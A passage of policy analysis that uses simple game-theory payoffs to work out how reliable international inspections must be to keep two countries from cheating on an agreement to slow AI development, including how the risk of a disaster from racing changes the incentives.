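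Now suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheater early enough for the other country to resume racing, in which case both get 2. Cheating on a country that keeps the agreement is then worth 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q. This is less than 3 when q is more than one-half, so an agreement can hold even if inspectors fail to catch nearly half of cheaters in time. If each inspection had a 30% chance of finding a secret project, two independent inspections would have a 51% chance, but they wouldn't be independent if the project were at a site no inspector knew about.

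Inspections still don't make pacing the best choice against a country that is certain to cheat. With q at 75%, a country that keeps the agreement while the other cheats gets 1.75 on average, slightly less than the 2 it would get by racing from the start. But it should sign and comply if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will do the same. The whole decision therefore depends on whether China would comply, and politicians who say it never would should be confident of that before they reject inspections that work this well.

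The more a cheater could gain, the more reliable inspections must be. Amodei thinks that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". If so, undetected cheating might be worth only 3.2 instead of 4, and a one-in-six chance of detection would deter it. But if self-improving AI could turn a few months' head start into a permanent one, cheating might be worth 10, and inspectors would have to catch it seven times out of eight.

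These figures hold only if a country that races ahead alone stays in control of what it builds. Suppose racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −10 to the racer, and pacing avoids it. The expected value of racing ahead alone then falls from 4 to 2.6, and a government that expected its rival to pace would do better to pace too, even without inspections.
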